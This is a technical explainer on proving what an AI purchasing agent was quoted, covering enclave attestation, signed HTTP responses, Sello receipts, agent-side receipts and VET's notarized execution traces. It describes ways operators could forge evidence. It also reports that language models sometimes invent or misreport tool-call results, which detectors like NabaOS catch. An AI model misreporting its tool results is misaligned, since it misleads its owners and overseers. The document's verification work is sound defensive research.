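Such a key can be used away from the machine it came from. An attacker can buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and sign a statement that an honest program is running in an enclave there when it is not. The attacker can then sign any price as if it came from that enclave, and a client that believes the statement will send the attacker its API key. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

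The danger therefore depends on who has access to the hardware. If the contractor who operates the purchasing agent also keeps the server in the office, the arbitrator should give the enclave's attestations little weight. Nitro Enclaves run on Amazon's own machines and Amazon signs their attestations, so an attacker can't simply buy a machine and practise on it. Rezabek (2026) says the usual assumption in such arrangements is that the cloud provider keeps the hardware physically safe.

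Anyone can buy AMD's chips, so an arbitrator who checks only AMD's signature can't rule out that the enclave ran on a server in the buyer's home. The arbitrator also needs evidence that it ran in a cloud provider's building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a research forum post, reports that Google Cloud's attestation included no real endorsement by Google for the type of enclave that Reclaim uses. Rezabek notes that Google does sign certificates for a security component of its virtual machines, which is partial evidence of location.

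Running enclaves from different manufacturers and requiring their answers to agree would protect against a flaw in one of them, but it would require several requests and give each enclave a copy of the API key. A purchasing agent can limit the risk from those copies by giving the enclaves a key that can only request quotes and keeping the key that can place orders out of them.

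## Responses signed by the server: HTTP Message Signatures and Sello receipts

Notaries, proxies and enclaves substitute for a signature from the supplier's server. If the server signed its quote, the buyer could save the signed quote and give it to the arbitrator, who would need only the supplier's public key to check it. The agent would call the API directly, and nobody outside the deal would see the request or the price. The arbitrator would have to trust only that the key belonged to the supplier and that nobody had stolen the matching private key. But the supplier would have to change its software, which the other methods don't require.

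### Building the signature into TLS

The first proposals added the signature to TLS itself. In TLS Evidence, a draft from 2006, the server signs one hash of everything it sent and another of everything it received. In TLS Sign, from 2007, the server signs each record separately. Ritzdorf and colleagues showed that a client could cheat with either scheme, because signing can start in the middle of a session. A buyer could ask for the price of 500 laptops, turn signing on, ask for the price of 40, and turn signing off as soon as the first answer arrived. The signed part of the session would contain a request for 40 laptops followed by the discounted price for 500.

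Ritzdorf and colleagues' own extension, TLS-N, starts recording right after the handshake. The server keeps only a hash of all records so far, their order and the time the session began. When the client asks for evidence, the server signs this summary with the private key of its TLS certificate, so it needs no new key. The client keeps the records and later chooses what to show. In the tests, the client could hide pieces as small as 16 bytes, but the proof always shows that something is missing. Otherwise, a buyer hiding an API key might also hide a second request without anyone noticing. For doubtful cases, the researchers suggest a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden text has the expected form.

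TLS-N added less than 1.5 milliseconds to requests with responses of up to 10 KB. The obstacle was that both client and server had to run modified software, which Guarnizo and Szalachowski count against it. Ritzdorf and colleagues had to modify Mozilla's TLS library and write a module for the Apache web server. *ROSEN* (2021), a later design, criticizes earlier proposals for making a server vouch for everything it sends in a session. A supplier might be willing to sign its quotes but not every product description sent over the same connection.

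The alternative is to sign responses in the application, above TLS. Ritzdorf and colleagues argued against this because every application would need its own implementation, and either new keys or access to the server's TLS key. HTTP has since gained a common signing standard, which addresses the first objection, but servers still need new keys or access to the TLS key.

### A signed quote, step by step

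*HTTP Message Signatures*, by Backman, Richer and Sporny, defines a way to sign chosen parts of an HTTP request or response. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's main protocols, published the standard in February 2024. A signature can cover the message body indirectly, through a header called Content-Digest that contains a hash of the body. *Digest Fields*, a companion standard by Polli and Pardue from the same month, defines this header. If the server signs the header, a recipient can detect later changes to the body because it will no longer match the signed hash.

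Suppose the agent sends this request:

```
GET /quote?model=L14&quantity=40 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.supplier.example
Authorization: Bearer (API key)
```

The server prepares its answer:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):

{"price": 612.00, "currency": "USD"}
```

To sign it, the server writes out the parts it wants to cover, one per line. Backman and colleagues call this text the signature base:

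```
"@status": 200
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@method";req: GET
"@authority";req: api.supplier.example
"@path";req: /quote
"@query";req: ?model=L14&quantity=40
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-type" "content-digest"
  "@method";req "@authority";req "@path";req "@query";req)
  ;created=1772445600;keyid="quotes-2026"
```

The first three lines come from the response. The four marked `req` come from the request, and `@authority` is the host the agent called. The last line, wrapped here to fit, lists what the signature covers and gives the time of signing (10:00 UTC on 2 March 2026) and the name of the key.

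The server signs this text with its private key and adds two headers to the response. `Signature-Input` contains the list from the last line, and `Signature` contains the signature, which is 64 bytes long with the common Ed25519 method. The server doesn't send the signature base, so anyone checking the signature has to rebuild it. To make that possible, the buyer needs to keep the request as well as the response.

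Weeks later, the arbitrator checks the quote as follows:

1. Hash the body and compare the result with the Content-Digest header.
2. Rebuild the signature base from the saved request and response.
3. Find the supplier's public key named "quotes-2026" and check the signature.
4. Read the list of covered parts to see whether it includes everything that matters.

Software that checks only the signature skips the first step and won't detect a changed body. If the supplier quoted 712 dollars, the buyer could change the price in the body to 612 dollars without changing the header, and the signature would still be valid.

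The arbitrator also has to check the type of key. In the standard, "signature" also covers tags made with a shared secret, and anyone who can verify such a tag can also forge one. A quote authenticated that way would be no better as evidence than an ordinary TLS record.

### Tying the answer to the question

The body in this example contains only a price and a currency. Without the lines marked `req`, the buyer could ask for a quote on 500 laptops and present the signed answer as the price for 40. The `@query` line prevents this because it contains the model and quantity.

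A server has to choose these lines carefully. In the worked example by Backman and colleagues, the server leaves out the query because the query doesn't affect the answer, but a quote API that left out the query would lose the quantity. If the agent sends its question in the request body, the server can cover it only when the request includes a Content-Digest header. The supplier can avoid both problems by repeating the model and quantity in the signed quote.

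An agent can ask for a signature with the Accept-Signature header, which lists the parts of the response it wants the server to sign. It can also send a random number for the server to include in the signature, which shows that the signature is new. The server may ignore the request, so a purchasing agent should check the signature before it orders, while it can still go to another supplier.

Another risk arises when an agent signs its request and the server's signature covers only the agent's signature, not the content the agent signed. This may not tie the response to that content, because with some signature methods, a cheater can construct a second key under which an existing signature is valid for a different message. The buyer could sign a request for 500 laptops, get the supplier's signed answer, and then construct a key that makes the same signature valid for a request for 40 laptops.

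Before the standard was final, its editors proposed that the server also sign the header that lists what the agent signed. Jackson, in *Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15*, objected in March 2023 that this header contains only the names of the signed parts, not their values. The published standard advises servers to sign all the parts that the agent signed, and not to sign the agent's signature.

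These signatures offer little selective disclosure. The arbitrator needs every covered value to rebuild the signature base. If the server covered the Authorization header, the buyer would have to reveal its API key, so the server should leave that header out of the signature. The hash also covers the whole body, so a buyer who wants to show the price but hide an account number in the same body would need a zero-knowledge proof. With TLSNotary or TLS-N, the buyer can leave the account number out.

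### Finding the supplier's key

HTTP Message Signatures has no equivalent of TLS certificates, which tie a key to a domain name. Backman and colleagues leave each application to define how a verifier finds the right key.

The supplier could publish its key on its website for the agent to fetch over TLS. This would assure the agent that the key is the supplier's, but if the supplier later removed the page, the buyer could show the arbitrator only a saved copy, which it could have forged. The arbitrator needs a source for the key that the buyer doesn't control and that still exists weeks later.

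For companies that trade regularly, it is simplest to print the public key in the purchase contract. A supplier that deals with strangers could use the private key of its TLS certificate to sign a list of its quote keys. The arbitrator can then check the chain from a certification authority to the supplier to the quote. The buyer should save the certificate along with the signed list, because the supplier will replace it. In PDFS, Guarnizo and Szalachowski's system for supplying data to smart contracts, the data provider similarly uses its TLS key to sign a description of its service, which points to the smart contract that authenticates its data.

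Backman and colleagues recommend changing signing keys from time to time, so that a stolen key is useful only briefly. A supplier that does this has to keep its old public keys available, with the dates it used them, or nobody can check its old quotes.

Theft of the signing key is a harder problem. The signer supplies the time in the `created` field, so a thief can backdate forged quotes, as with a stolen enclave key. Genuine quotes then become doubtful too. A supplier that regretted a price could even falsely claim that its key was stolen.

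The buyer can protect itself by getting independent evidence of when the signed quote existed. For TLS-N proofs, Ritzdorf and colleagues suggest using a timestamping service or posting a hash to a blockchain, and either would work here. If the buyer posted the quote's hash to a blockchain in March and the theft happened in May, the quote is still good evidence. The buyer can do this without the supplier's help and without revealing the price.

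### Changes on the way

An HTTP response often passes through several machines between the supplier's application and the agent. These machines may reorder headers, add their own or convert the message to another version of HTTP. The rules for the signature base put each covered value into a standard form, so most of these changes don't invalidate the signature.

Changes to the body make verification fail. Content-Digest is a hash of the body as the server sent it, including any compression. If a delivery service between the supplier's server and the agent compresses the quote differently, the hash no longer matches, even though the price is the same. The delivery service would then have to compute a new hash and sign the message again, and the arbitrator would have to rely on the delivery service's signature for the price instead of the supplier's.

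The buyer's own software can cause the same problem. Programs usually decompress a response before passing it on, so if an operator saves only the readable text, its hash may not match. The operator needs to save the original bytes or ask for an uncompressed response. Pardue and West (2025), who work at Cloudflare and Google, proposed an additional header with a hash of the uncompressed content, which would solve this.

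Addresses can also change. A gateway may receive the request at `api.supplier.example` and forward it to an internal machine with another name. If the server signs the internal name, the agent can't rebuild the signature base, because it never received that name. The supplier has to configure its server to sign the public name.

These signatures take extra care, but the application that set the price can produce them itself. TLS protects only one connection at a time. If a delivery service ends the buyer's connection and opens another to the supplier, a notary, a proxy verifier or TLS-N can establish only what the delivery service sent. If the application signs its quotes before they leave the supplier's systems, the signature can establish what the application sent.

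### Who signs responses today

Nobody seems to have counted the services that sign their responses under the standard. Agents use it to sign requests instead, so that websites can identify them. API Evangelist, a website about API standards, mentions new ways for agents to authenticate themselves with HTTP Message Signatures. AWS Signature Version 4, an older scheme that Backman and colleagues mention as a source of ideas, also signs requests.

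A signed request helps the supplier prove that the buyer's agent ordered 40 laptops, but it does not help the buyer prove what the supplier quoted. An operator who reads that an API "supports HTTP Message Signatures" should therefore check which side signs.

### Sello: a receipt for the agent's owner

*Notarized Agents* describes Juan Figuera's Sello protocol, which also makes the called service sign. But Sello is meant for the agent's owner, the person or company the agent acts for, when someone else operates the agent. In the laptop example, the company owns the purchasing agent and a contractor operates it. The company wants to know what the agent did, even if the contractor has rewritten the logs.

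A call to the supplier would go like this:

1. **Token.** The agent presents an authorization token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the company. Whoever issued the token has signed it.
2. **Call.** The supplier's server checks the token and answers the request.
3. **Receipt.** The server writes a receipt with the type of call, the outcome, the time, a hash of the request and a hash of the response.
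4. **Encryption and signature.** The server encrypts the receipt to the company's key and signs the result with its own.
5. **Publication.** The server sends the signed receipt to a public log.
6. **Retrieval.** The company searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts it finds.

The token gives the supplier the owner's key. The supplier has no directory in which to look up an agent's owner, and it can't rely on the agent for the key, because a dishonest contractor would supply its own. The contractor can't replace the key inside the token without invalidating the issuer's signature.

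The log is an append-only Merkle tree. Independent parties also sign its root, so the operator can't quietly alter or delete a receipt. Outsiders can't read the receipts, but they can see which service signed each one and which receipts belong to the same token, so a competitor could count how often one agent calls the supplier. The contractor has the token and can find all of the token's receipts, but can't decrypt them.

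Each receipt is 467 bytes, however long the response is. On an Apple M2 laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and an owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. These tests used a simulated log inside the same program, so they leave out the time to send a receipt over a network. A service could send the receipt after answering the agent.

Receipts stay small because they contain hashes instead of the request and response. The company can't read the price from a receipt, so someone has to keep the response. If the contractor's log shows $612 and the supplier's log shows $712, the company can hash both versions and see which one matches the receipt. If both sides have lost the original, the hash is of little use unless the company can reconstruct the rest of the response and try likely prices.

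Sello protects the company against its contractor much better than against its supplier. A dishonest supplier could send the agent a quote of $612 and publish a receipt for $712. The company would notice that the receipt didn't match the saved response, but it couldn't tell whether the supplier or the contractor had lied. A signature on the response itself avoids this problem because the agent can check it before placing an order. Sello could offer similar protection only if the owner's software retrieved and checked the receipt before the agent ordered.

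Showing a receipt to the arbitrator also takes an extra step because the supplier signs the encrypted version. The company would have to disclose the decryption key for that one receipt without exposing the private key that opens all the others. *Notarized Agents* suggests an extension that encrypts receipts to a regulator's key as well as the owner's. The parties to a purchase contract could do the same for an arbitrator they name in advance.

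The owner looks up a service's public key in a registry, a signed file that lists services and their keys. *Notarized Agents* calls this a temporary solution. Old keys remain in the registry so that old receipts stay valid. If a key is stolen, the owner rejects receipts signed with it that reached the log after the key's cancellation date. The log supplies the time, so a thief can't backdate a forged receipt. Forgeries that reach the log between the theft and the cancellation still pass.

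### Missing receipts

A notary can't stop an operator from querying a supplier ten times and showing only the lowest quote. If the supplier issues Sello receipts, each query leaves a record that the operator can't erase, but the company learns about all ten only if the log returns every receipt.

*Notarized Agents* calls the first weakness the suppression attack. If the agent calls no service that issues receipts, the log stays empty. The company can't tell an idle agent from one that did its work elsewhere, such as buying from a supplier that doesn't use Sello. A possible remedy is to have certain services publish a receipt every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent calls them, so that a gap would reveal interference. Figuera has not built this, and an operator could try to block those receipts too. They also wouldn't reveal a call to a supplier outside the scheme.

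The second weakness is that the log can prove it contains a receipt, but not that it has returned every receipt that matches a search. If twenty exist and the log's operator returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. Receipts can also be missed without bad intent. Rekor, the existing public log that Sello uses, doesn't index receipts by token, so searches need extra software that may miss some. The company might also search one log when the supplier used another.

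*Notarized Agents* lists three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs. The first version of Sello includes none of them. Until one is in place, the company can rely on the receipts it finds, but a missing receipt does not prove that no call took place.

### Receipts signed on the agent's side

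Many other systems issue signed receipts for what agents do. Most are easier to adopt than Sello because software on the agent's side signs the receipts, so the called service doesn't have to cooperate. These receipts solve a different problem, which is that a language model may invent or misreport the results of its calls.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents such a system, called NabaOS. The language model asks the runtime, the program that runs the agent, to call the supplier's API. The runtime records a hash of the response, along with key facts such as the price, and signs the record with a secret the model can't see. It then compares the model's answer with the record. If the API returned a price of $712 and the model tells the user $612, the runtime can flag the error.

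Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an error. NabaOS caught 94.2 percent of invented calls, 89.1 percent of misreported facts and 91 percent of errors overall. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of correct answers. The check took about 12 milliseconds. Basu planted the errors systematically, so real mistakes may be harder to catch.

None of this stops an operator from lying, because the operator controls the runtime and its secret and can change 712 to 612 before the runtime signs the record. The arbitrator needs the secret to check the signature, and could then forge records too. According to the paper's formula, the signature also doesn't cover the recorded facts or the number of results, although Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate it.

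*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key out of the agent's program. A separate program on the same machine passes messages between the agent and its tools, and signs a receipt for each call. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to other software. Each receipt records whether the call succeeded, failed, was rejected by the tool before running, or was interrupted by a tool crash. If the supplier's tool rejects the order and the agent reports "I ordered 40 laptops", the software finds no successful call to support the claim.

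In 60 live tests, Epistemic Guard caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 true ones. Maxwell accepts this because a false alarm only makes the agent retry its answer.

Epistemic Guard uses public-key signatures, so the arbitrator could check its receipts but not forge them. However, the signing key is on the operator's machine, and Maxwell's design assumes that this machine and the software that starts the agent can be trusted. Maxwell also notes that if a tool reports false results, the receipt will be false but validly signed.

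The useful thing to ask about any agent receipt is therefore who holds the signing key. Most of the systems that *Notarized Agents* compares leave it with the agent's operator or platform:

| System | Who signs | Can a dishonest operator forge a receipt? |
|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The agent's runtime | Yes |
| Epistemic Guard | A separate program on the operator's machine | Yes |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs | Yes |
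| AgentROA | The operator's network gateway | Yes |
| Signet, from version 0.4 | The agent's side and the tool server | Not the server's part, if someone else runs the server |
| Sello | The called service | No, if someone else runs the service |

The condition in the last two rows matters because operators often run tool servers on their own machines. If the contractor installs a program that fetches quotes from the supplier, a receipt signed by that program is signed by the contractor. The receipt is independent evidence of what the supplier sent only if the supplier holds the signing key.

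### Why suppliers rarely sign

*Notarized Agents* puts Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero and explains that no law requires services to issue receipts, and neither business partners nor users are asking for them. TLS-N and Sello each typically add less than two milliseconds to a response as short as a price quote, so computing time is not what keeps services from issuing receipts.

Signing a response mostly benefits someone other than the server's operator. If a supplier's software misprices a laptop, a signed quote gives the buyer strong evidence against the supplier, which could more easily dispute an unsigned one. The supplier also has to protect a signing key, keep old keys available for years and make sure that its delivery service doesn't break the signatures. Websites that don't want others to reuse their data have another reason not to sign, because a signature makes copies more valuable.

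Signing quotes can protect a supplier, though. In the laptop dispute, the supplier can't prove that it quoted 712 dollars, since its server log is no better evidence than the buyer's. Signing a copy of the quote afterwards wouldn't help, because it could sign any price it liked. But if it signs every quote and its terms of sale state that only signed quotes are binding, a buyer who claims a price of 612 dollars must produce a signed quote for that amount, and a forged log won't be enough. This should appeal to suppliers that expect many orders from agents whose operators they don't know.

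*Notarized Agents* proposes three other ways to get services to issue receipts. One is regulation. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, and companies that use such systems must keep the logs for six months. Regulators could demand receipts as a form of log. But these duties apply to those who build and use AI systems, not to a supplier whose API an agent calls. An agent that buys laptops would also probably not count as high-risk.

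Payment is a more promising route. Companies such as Stripe are building payment systems for agents, and these could pay a service only after it has issued a receipt. One payment company could get thousands of sellers to issue receipts at once, and it also benefits from clear evidence when a customer disputes a charge. The last proposal is for owners to pay more for services that issue receipts. *Notarized Agents* expects this to take time because owners first have to learn what receipts are worth.

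In PDFS, a design proposed by Guarnizo and Szalachowski, a data provider puts its data in a Merkle tree and records each new root in a smart contract, which checks that the provider has only added entries and not changed old ones. To use an entry, another smart contract checks it against the root and pays the provider a fee directly. This suits public data with many users, such as share prices, but works poorly for a private quote because the provider publishes the entries for everyone to read.

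A large customer can get signed responses without waiting for any of these changes. For example, a company that regularly buys laptops can require signed quotes in its purchase contract and print the supplier's public key there. An agent that visits an unfamiliar shop once doesn't have the leverage to require this.

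## VET: notarizing the calls of a working agent

Without signed quotes, an agent's evidence has to come from a notary, a proxy or an enclave. Most tests of those systems covered one short exchange, but a working agent makes many calls in a row. A large share of them go to the language model that chooses its next step, and that model usually runs on another company's servers. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) is a framework for proving what happened over a whole run. Grigor and colleagues at the University of Oxford published it in December 2025, with measurements of notarized calls to five language models.

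### A dishonest operator and honest services

VET's main adversary is the host, meaning the operator and the machine that runs the agent's software. The operator may tamper with inputs and outputs or swap the model for a cheaper one, but can't break standard cryptography. Grigor and colleagues assume that the services the agent calls, including the language model's API, work as specified and don't collude with the operator. They also assume that whoever checks the evidence follows the rules but may try to learn the operator's API keys or secret prompts.

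These assumptions fit agents that consist of a small program on the operator's machine and outside services. They matter most when the people affected can't run the agent themselves, for example when it manages a shared fund or arbitrates disputes. Grigor and colleagues looked at seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and concluded that none makes an agent fully independent of whoever runs it.

Assuming that services are honest means trusting them to run the requested model. A notarized response from Anthropic's API shows that Anthropic's server answered a request for Claude Haiku 4.5, but not that this model wrote the answer. The tests reached OpenAI's GPT-4o through RedPill, a separate company, so a notarized transcript of those calls would show RedPill's domain. Anyone relying on it would have to trust RedPill to have used that model.

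A zero-knowledge proof of the model's own computation would remove this assumption, but it is far too slow. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof that takes about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with only 61,000 parameters. A notarized call to a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters took 2.93 seconds.

### The Agent Identity Document

To check a run, an outsider has to know what the agent was supposed to be. VET records this in an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the language model, every tool the agent may use, and how to verify each one. For the purchasing agent, the main entries might be:

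| Entry | Language model | Quote tool |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Anthropic's API, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The supplier's quote API |
| How text becomes a request | Hash of a function called Inject | Hash of its own Inject function |
| How a response becomes text | Hash of a function called Parse | Hash of its own Parse function |
| Type of proof | TLSNotary, with the protocol version and the notary's public key | The same |

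The agent's ID is a hash of the whole document. If the contractor switches to another model or notary, the ID changes, and the buyer's finance department can refuse evidence from an agent it didn't approve.

Different tools can use different kinds of proof. Grigor and colleagues show that if each kind is sound, the combined proof is sound, but only against attackers that every proof in it can withstand. An attacker who can break into an enclave can therefore defeat the proof of any run that relied on one, even if the notary was secure.

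### From the model's text to a web request and back

A language model reads and writes text, while a notary deals with HTTP requests and responses. Inject and Parse translate between the two. Suppose the finance department tells the agent to buy 40 laptops if they cost less than 650 dollars each:

1. The operator's software sends this instruction to the language model. The model answers that it wants to use the quote tool for 40 units of model L14.
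2. Inject turns the model's answer into the request `GET /quote?model=L14&quantity=40`.
3. The supplier's server responds in JSON, and Parse extracts "612.00 USD".
4. The software adds this text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model decides to place the order.

The operator collects a proof for each call. For a notarized call, the verifier checks the notary's signature and the server's domain. It then checks the request and response against the Inject and Parse functions in the AID. Finally, it checks that the output in question matches the text these functions produce. The verifier also compares the calls with each other. For example, the price in the supplier's response in step 3 has to reappear in the request to the model in step 4.

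This comparison can expose an operator who changes a genuine quote of 712 dollars to 612 before the model reads it, because the false price in the notarized request to the model would contradict the notarized quote. A proof of the quote alone can't expose the change. The operator could still replay or leave out whole runs.

The verifier has to check the entire conversation, matching every earlier answer in a request with a notarized response, because a model's API accepts whatever history it receives. Anthropic states in its documentation that developers can write earlier turns in Claude's name. An operator could therefore insert a turn in which Claude appears to have already agreed to pay 712 dollars.

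VET allows the operator to hide secret prompts, which makes the check harder because a hidden passage could contain an instruction such as "accept any price from this supplier". The model's approval would then be genuine but worthless, since the model was told to give it. The AID could contain a hash of the secret prompt, and the operator could prove in zero knowledge that the hidden text has this hash. TLSNotary supports proofs of this kind, but they aren't among the checks that Grigor and colleagues list.

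### Why long conversations strain the notary

In MPC-TLS, the prover and notary have to prepare for a certain amount of data before they contact the server. Grigor and colleagues call the resulting connection a channel, and the work of setting it up grows in proportion to its capacity. The simplest plan is to open one large channel to the model's API and send every call through it.

This works badly because most model APIs don't keep the conversation between calls, so each call has to send all of it again. In the tests, each round added a prompt of 500 bytes and an answer of 1 KB. If each request contains all earlier prompts and answers, the first is 0.5 KB long, the sixth 8 KB and the 32nd 47 KB. A single channel for 32 rounds would need room for about 760 KB of requests, of which only 16 KB is new text. The larger notaries in the tests allowed 64 KB in each direction per channel, and in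 practice the single channel handled only six rounds.

Grigor and colleagues instead opened a new channel for each call. While the model worked on one answer, the operator's software prepared the next channel, with enough extra capacity for the longer conversation. For a six-round session, set-up before the first call fell from 9.8 seconds to about 1.5, and the operator no longer had to decide in advance how many rounds to allow. Each message took slightly longer, about 2.5 seconds instead of 2.1, because the preparation ran at the same time. A six-round session would take about 16.5 seconds, compared with 22.4 for the single channel. Sessions could reach 32 rounds, since each channel had to hold only one request and its answer.

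This strategy still retransmits some repeated context, because the channels grow to carry the old text again, although the paper describes it as avoiding this. By TLSNotary's estimate of 25 MB per session plus 10 MB per kilobyte sent, the 32nd call would require uploading about 495 MB to the notary, and all 32 calls about 8.4 GB.

### What the calls cost

Grigor and colleagues ran the agent on a Google Cloud machine with four virtual processors. The connection to their own notary carried about 5 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of 5 milliseconds. They compared direct calls with calls through a TEE proxy and with notarized calls:

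| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarized, 1st call | Notarized, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
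| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

Notarization added a similar number of seconds whichever model answered, between 0.6 and 1.1 for the first call and between 4.3 and 5.2 for the 32nd. The added time depends on how much text the operator sends, not on the model's size. A slow model also gives the software more time to prepare the next channel without a noticeable delay. The relative slowdown varies widely because some models answer faster than others. The same five seconds roughly double the time of a call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and make a call to the smaller Mistral model take nearly eight times as long.

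Grigor and colleagues summarize the overhead as "typically under 3×", which is fair for short exchanges and slower models but too low for a fast model in a long conversation. Every first call in the table is under 3×, but by the 32nd call only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still is. Over a whole 32-round session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the notarized calls took 136.1 seconds, about 2.4 times the 57.6 seconds that 32 direct calls would take at 1.8 seconds each. If the delay rose evenly between the first call and the last, a session with the smaller Mistral model would take almost five times as long as direct calls.

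The direct times come from a single call without any history. A direct call with 47 KB of earlier conversation would take somewhat longer, so the ratios for the 32nd call overstate how much notarizing slows a call. The first-call figures seem to leave out set-up time. Elsewhere, Grigor and colleagues report 2.69 and 2.93 seconds for a single notarized call to the two Mistral models, about 1.3 seconds more than in the table. With those times, an isolated call takes 3.6 and 3.3 times as long as a direct one. An agent that knows it will soon need the model can do the set-up in advance, as with a price quote.

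The VET tests also benefited from a fast network. On a home cable connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, sending 495 MB for the 32nd call would take more than three minutes. TLSNotary measured 14.5 seconds on such a connection for a single exchange with a 1 KB request. TLSNotary has become a little faster since the VET tests, which used version alpha.12, but the 8 to 16 percent gain from alpha.13 to alpha.14 makes little difference for long conversations.

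### Shortening what the agent sends

Many agents send far more than 47 KB. According to InfoQ, a coding agent may go through 10, 20 or more than 50 rounds as it reads code, runs tests and fixes errors, and its requests can grow to hundreds of kilobytes. By TLSNotary's estimate, a 200 KB request would require about 2 GB of upload. The request would also be three times the size VET's channels allow.

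TLSNotary's fast path doesn't help here. The request contains the API key, so the whole request, including the growing history, stays on the slow path.

Grigor and colleagues suggest having the agent periodically summarize older parts of the conversation, as coding assistants already do. This keeps requests short, but the verifier can no longer compare the original text with the earlier proofs. The model would have to write the summary in a separate notarized call. Otherwise, an operator could replace the quote of 712 dollars with a summary that mentions 612.

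A newer option is to let the model's provider store the conversation. A request to OpenAI's API can give the ID of an earlier response instead of repeating the conversation. Anthropic has a similar trial feature called message threads. If each of the 32 requests in VET's test contained only the new 500 bytes, the total upload would fall from about 8.4 GB to just under 1 GB. Anthropic's threads expire five minutes after the last request, so an agent that waits longer for a supplier would have to send everything again.

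The notarized request no longer contains what the model read, only an ID. The verifier has to follow the IDs back through the earlier notarized responses and trust the provider to have attached the right conversation. VET already assumes that providers are honest, so this requires little extra trust.

OpenAI also has a mode that keeps one connection open for a whole session and sends only new text over it. The company reports that runs with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40 percent faster this way. A single notarized channel might then be enough, and in the 32-round example it would need room for only 16 KB of requests. But the operator would again have to estimate the length of the session in advance, and the prover and notary would have to decrypt each answer together while the connection was open.

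TLSNotary's proxy mode, which appeared four months after VET, would also greatly reduce the overhead of long requests, but it relies on nobody redirecting the verifier's connection to the model's provider.

### A TEE as proxy or as notary

A TEE proxy adds little time to a call. The increase was at most 18 percent in the table, and Grigor and colleagues put the range at about 1 to 20 percent. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a later gateway for model calls that runs in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Checking the enclave's hardware attestation and setting up an encrypted session each took less than 5 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases, and a client does both only once per session. The gateway carried 30 live requests to GPT-5.5, up to eight at a time, and the client accepted the signed record for each.

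In both systems the enclave sees the API key and any secret prompt, so Grigor and colleagues also tested putting a notary, which can't read the conversation, inside an enclave. A 32-round session took 152.0 seconds with this notary, 12 percent longer than the 136.1 seconds with an ordinary one. As long as the enclave is secure, an outsider no longer has to rely on the notary's owner alone.

### VeriTrade, an agent with two kinds of proof

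To try VET on a realistic task, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It gets prices from CoinGecko, a price-tracking service, and forecasts from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to trade, and the agent trades on an exchange, CoW Swap. The operator's software collects the proofs for each decision and submits them with the trade. Anyone can inspect the proofs on a web page.

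VeriTrade notarizes its calls to Claude with TLSNotary because the calls contain an API key and may contain a secret trading strategy. Its requests for market data contain nothing secret, so they go through a TEE proxy that runs on Intel hardware. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the calls to Claude also went through a TEE proxy. For an agent that trades only occasionally, 1.6 seconds is a small delay to accept for keeping the key and the strategy out of the enclave.

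As a result, all of VeriTrade's market data depended on trust in hardware. The notary authenticated the conversation with Claude, but the prices in it came from the enclave. An operator who broke the enclave, for instance with one of the physical attacks of autumn 2025, could report a false price, and Claude would then make a genuine decision based on it. The published excerpt of VeriTrade's AID includes the enclave's type and public key but no hash of the program inside, so a verifier would also need the hardware attestation that links that key to the program.

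Grigor and colleagues chose the type of proof based on whether a call contains secrets. That criterion covers how much privacy a call needs, but a trader can lose as much money through a forged public price as through a forged private one. The TEE proxy is defensible for VeriTrade because many others record the prices of traded cryptocurrencies, so anyone can later compare a suspicious figure with another source. This check wouldn't work for a quote that a supplier gave to one buyer, because nobody else has a copy.

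A notary suits the purchasing agent's request for the supplier's quote, because the request contains the secret API key and the dispute over the answer is worth 4,000 dollars. If the agent also looks up a public exchange rate to convert the price, a TEE proxy is good enough for that lookup.

In *TessPay*, a design for agent payments by Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), the required proof depends instead on the transaction's value. The system uses TLSNotary to record the call that hands a task to an agent and the agent's calls to its model and tools. A smart contract holds the buyer's money until the required proofs arrive. Payments under 10 dollars may go through without notarization. From 10 to 1,000 dollars, each transaction needs its own TLSNotary session. Above that, the system requires several notaries or an additional hardware attestation, and may delay payment to allow time for a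 challenge. The order for 40 laptops would fall into the top group.

A rule based on value works for VeriTrade's calls only if the operator counts what depends on a response, not what the call itself costs. A request for a share price is free, but the agent may stake thousands of dollars on the answer.

### Running VET since the tests

Nobody else seems to have published a repeat of VET's measurements, and anyone repeating them would have to supply the notary. Grigor and colleagues tested two notaries of their own and a public one run by PSE, the lab behind TLSNotary. The public notary accepted only 4 KB of requests per session, enough for the first three rounds of the test conversation. PSE has since shut it down, and TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)* says the project removed the notary server from its software in version alpha.13. The old source code is still available for anyone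 who wants to maintain a copy.

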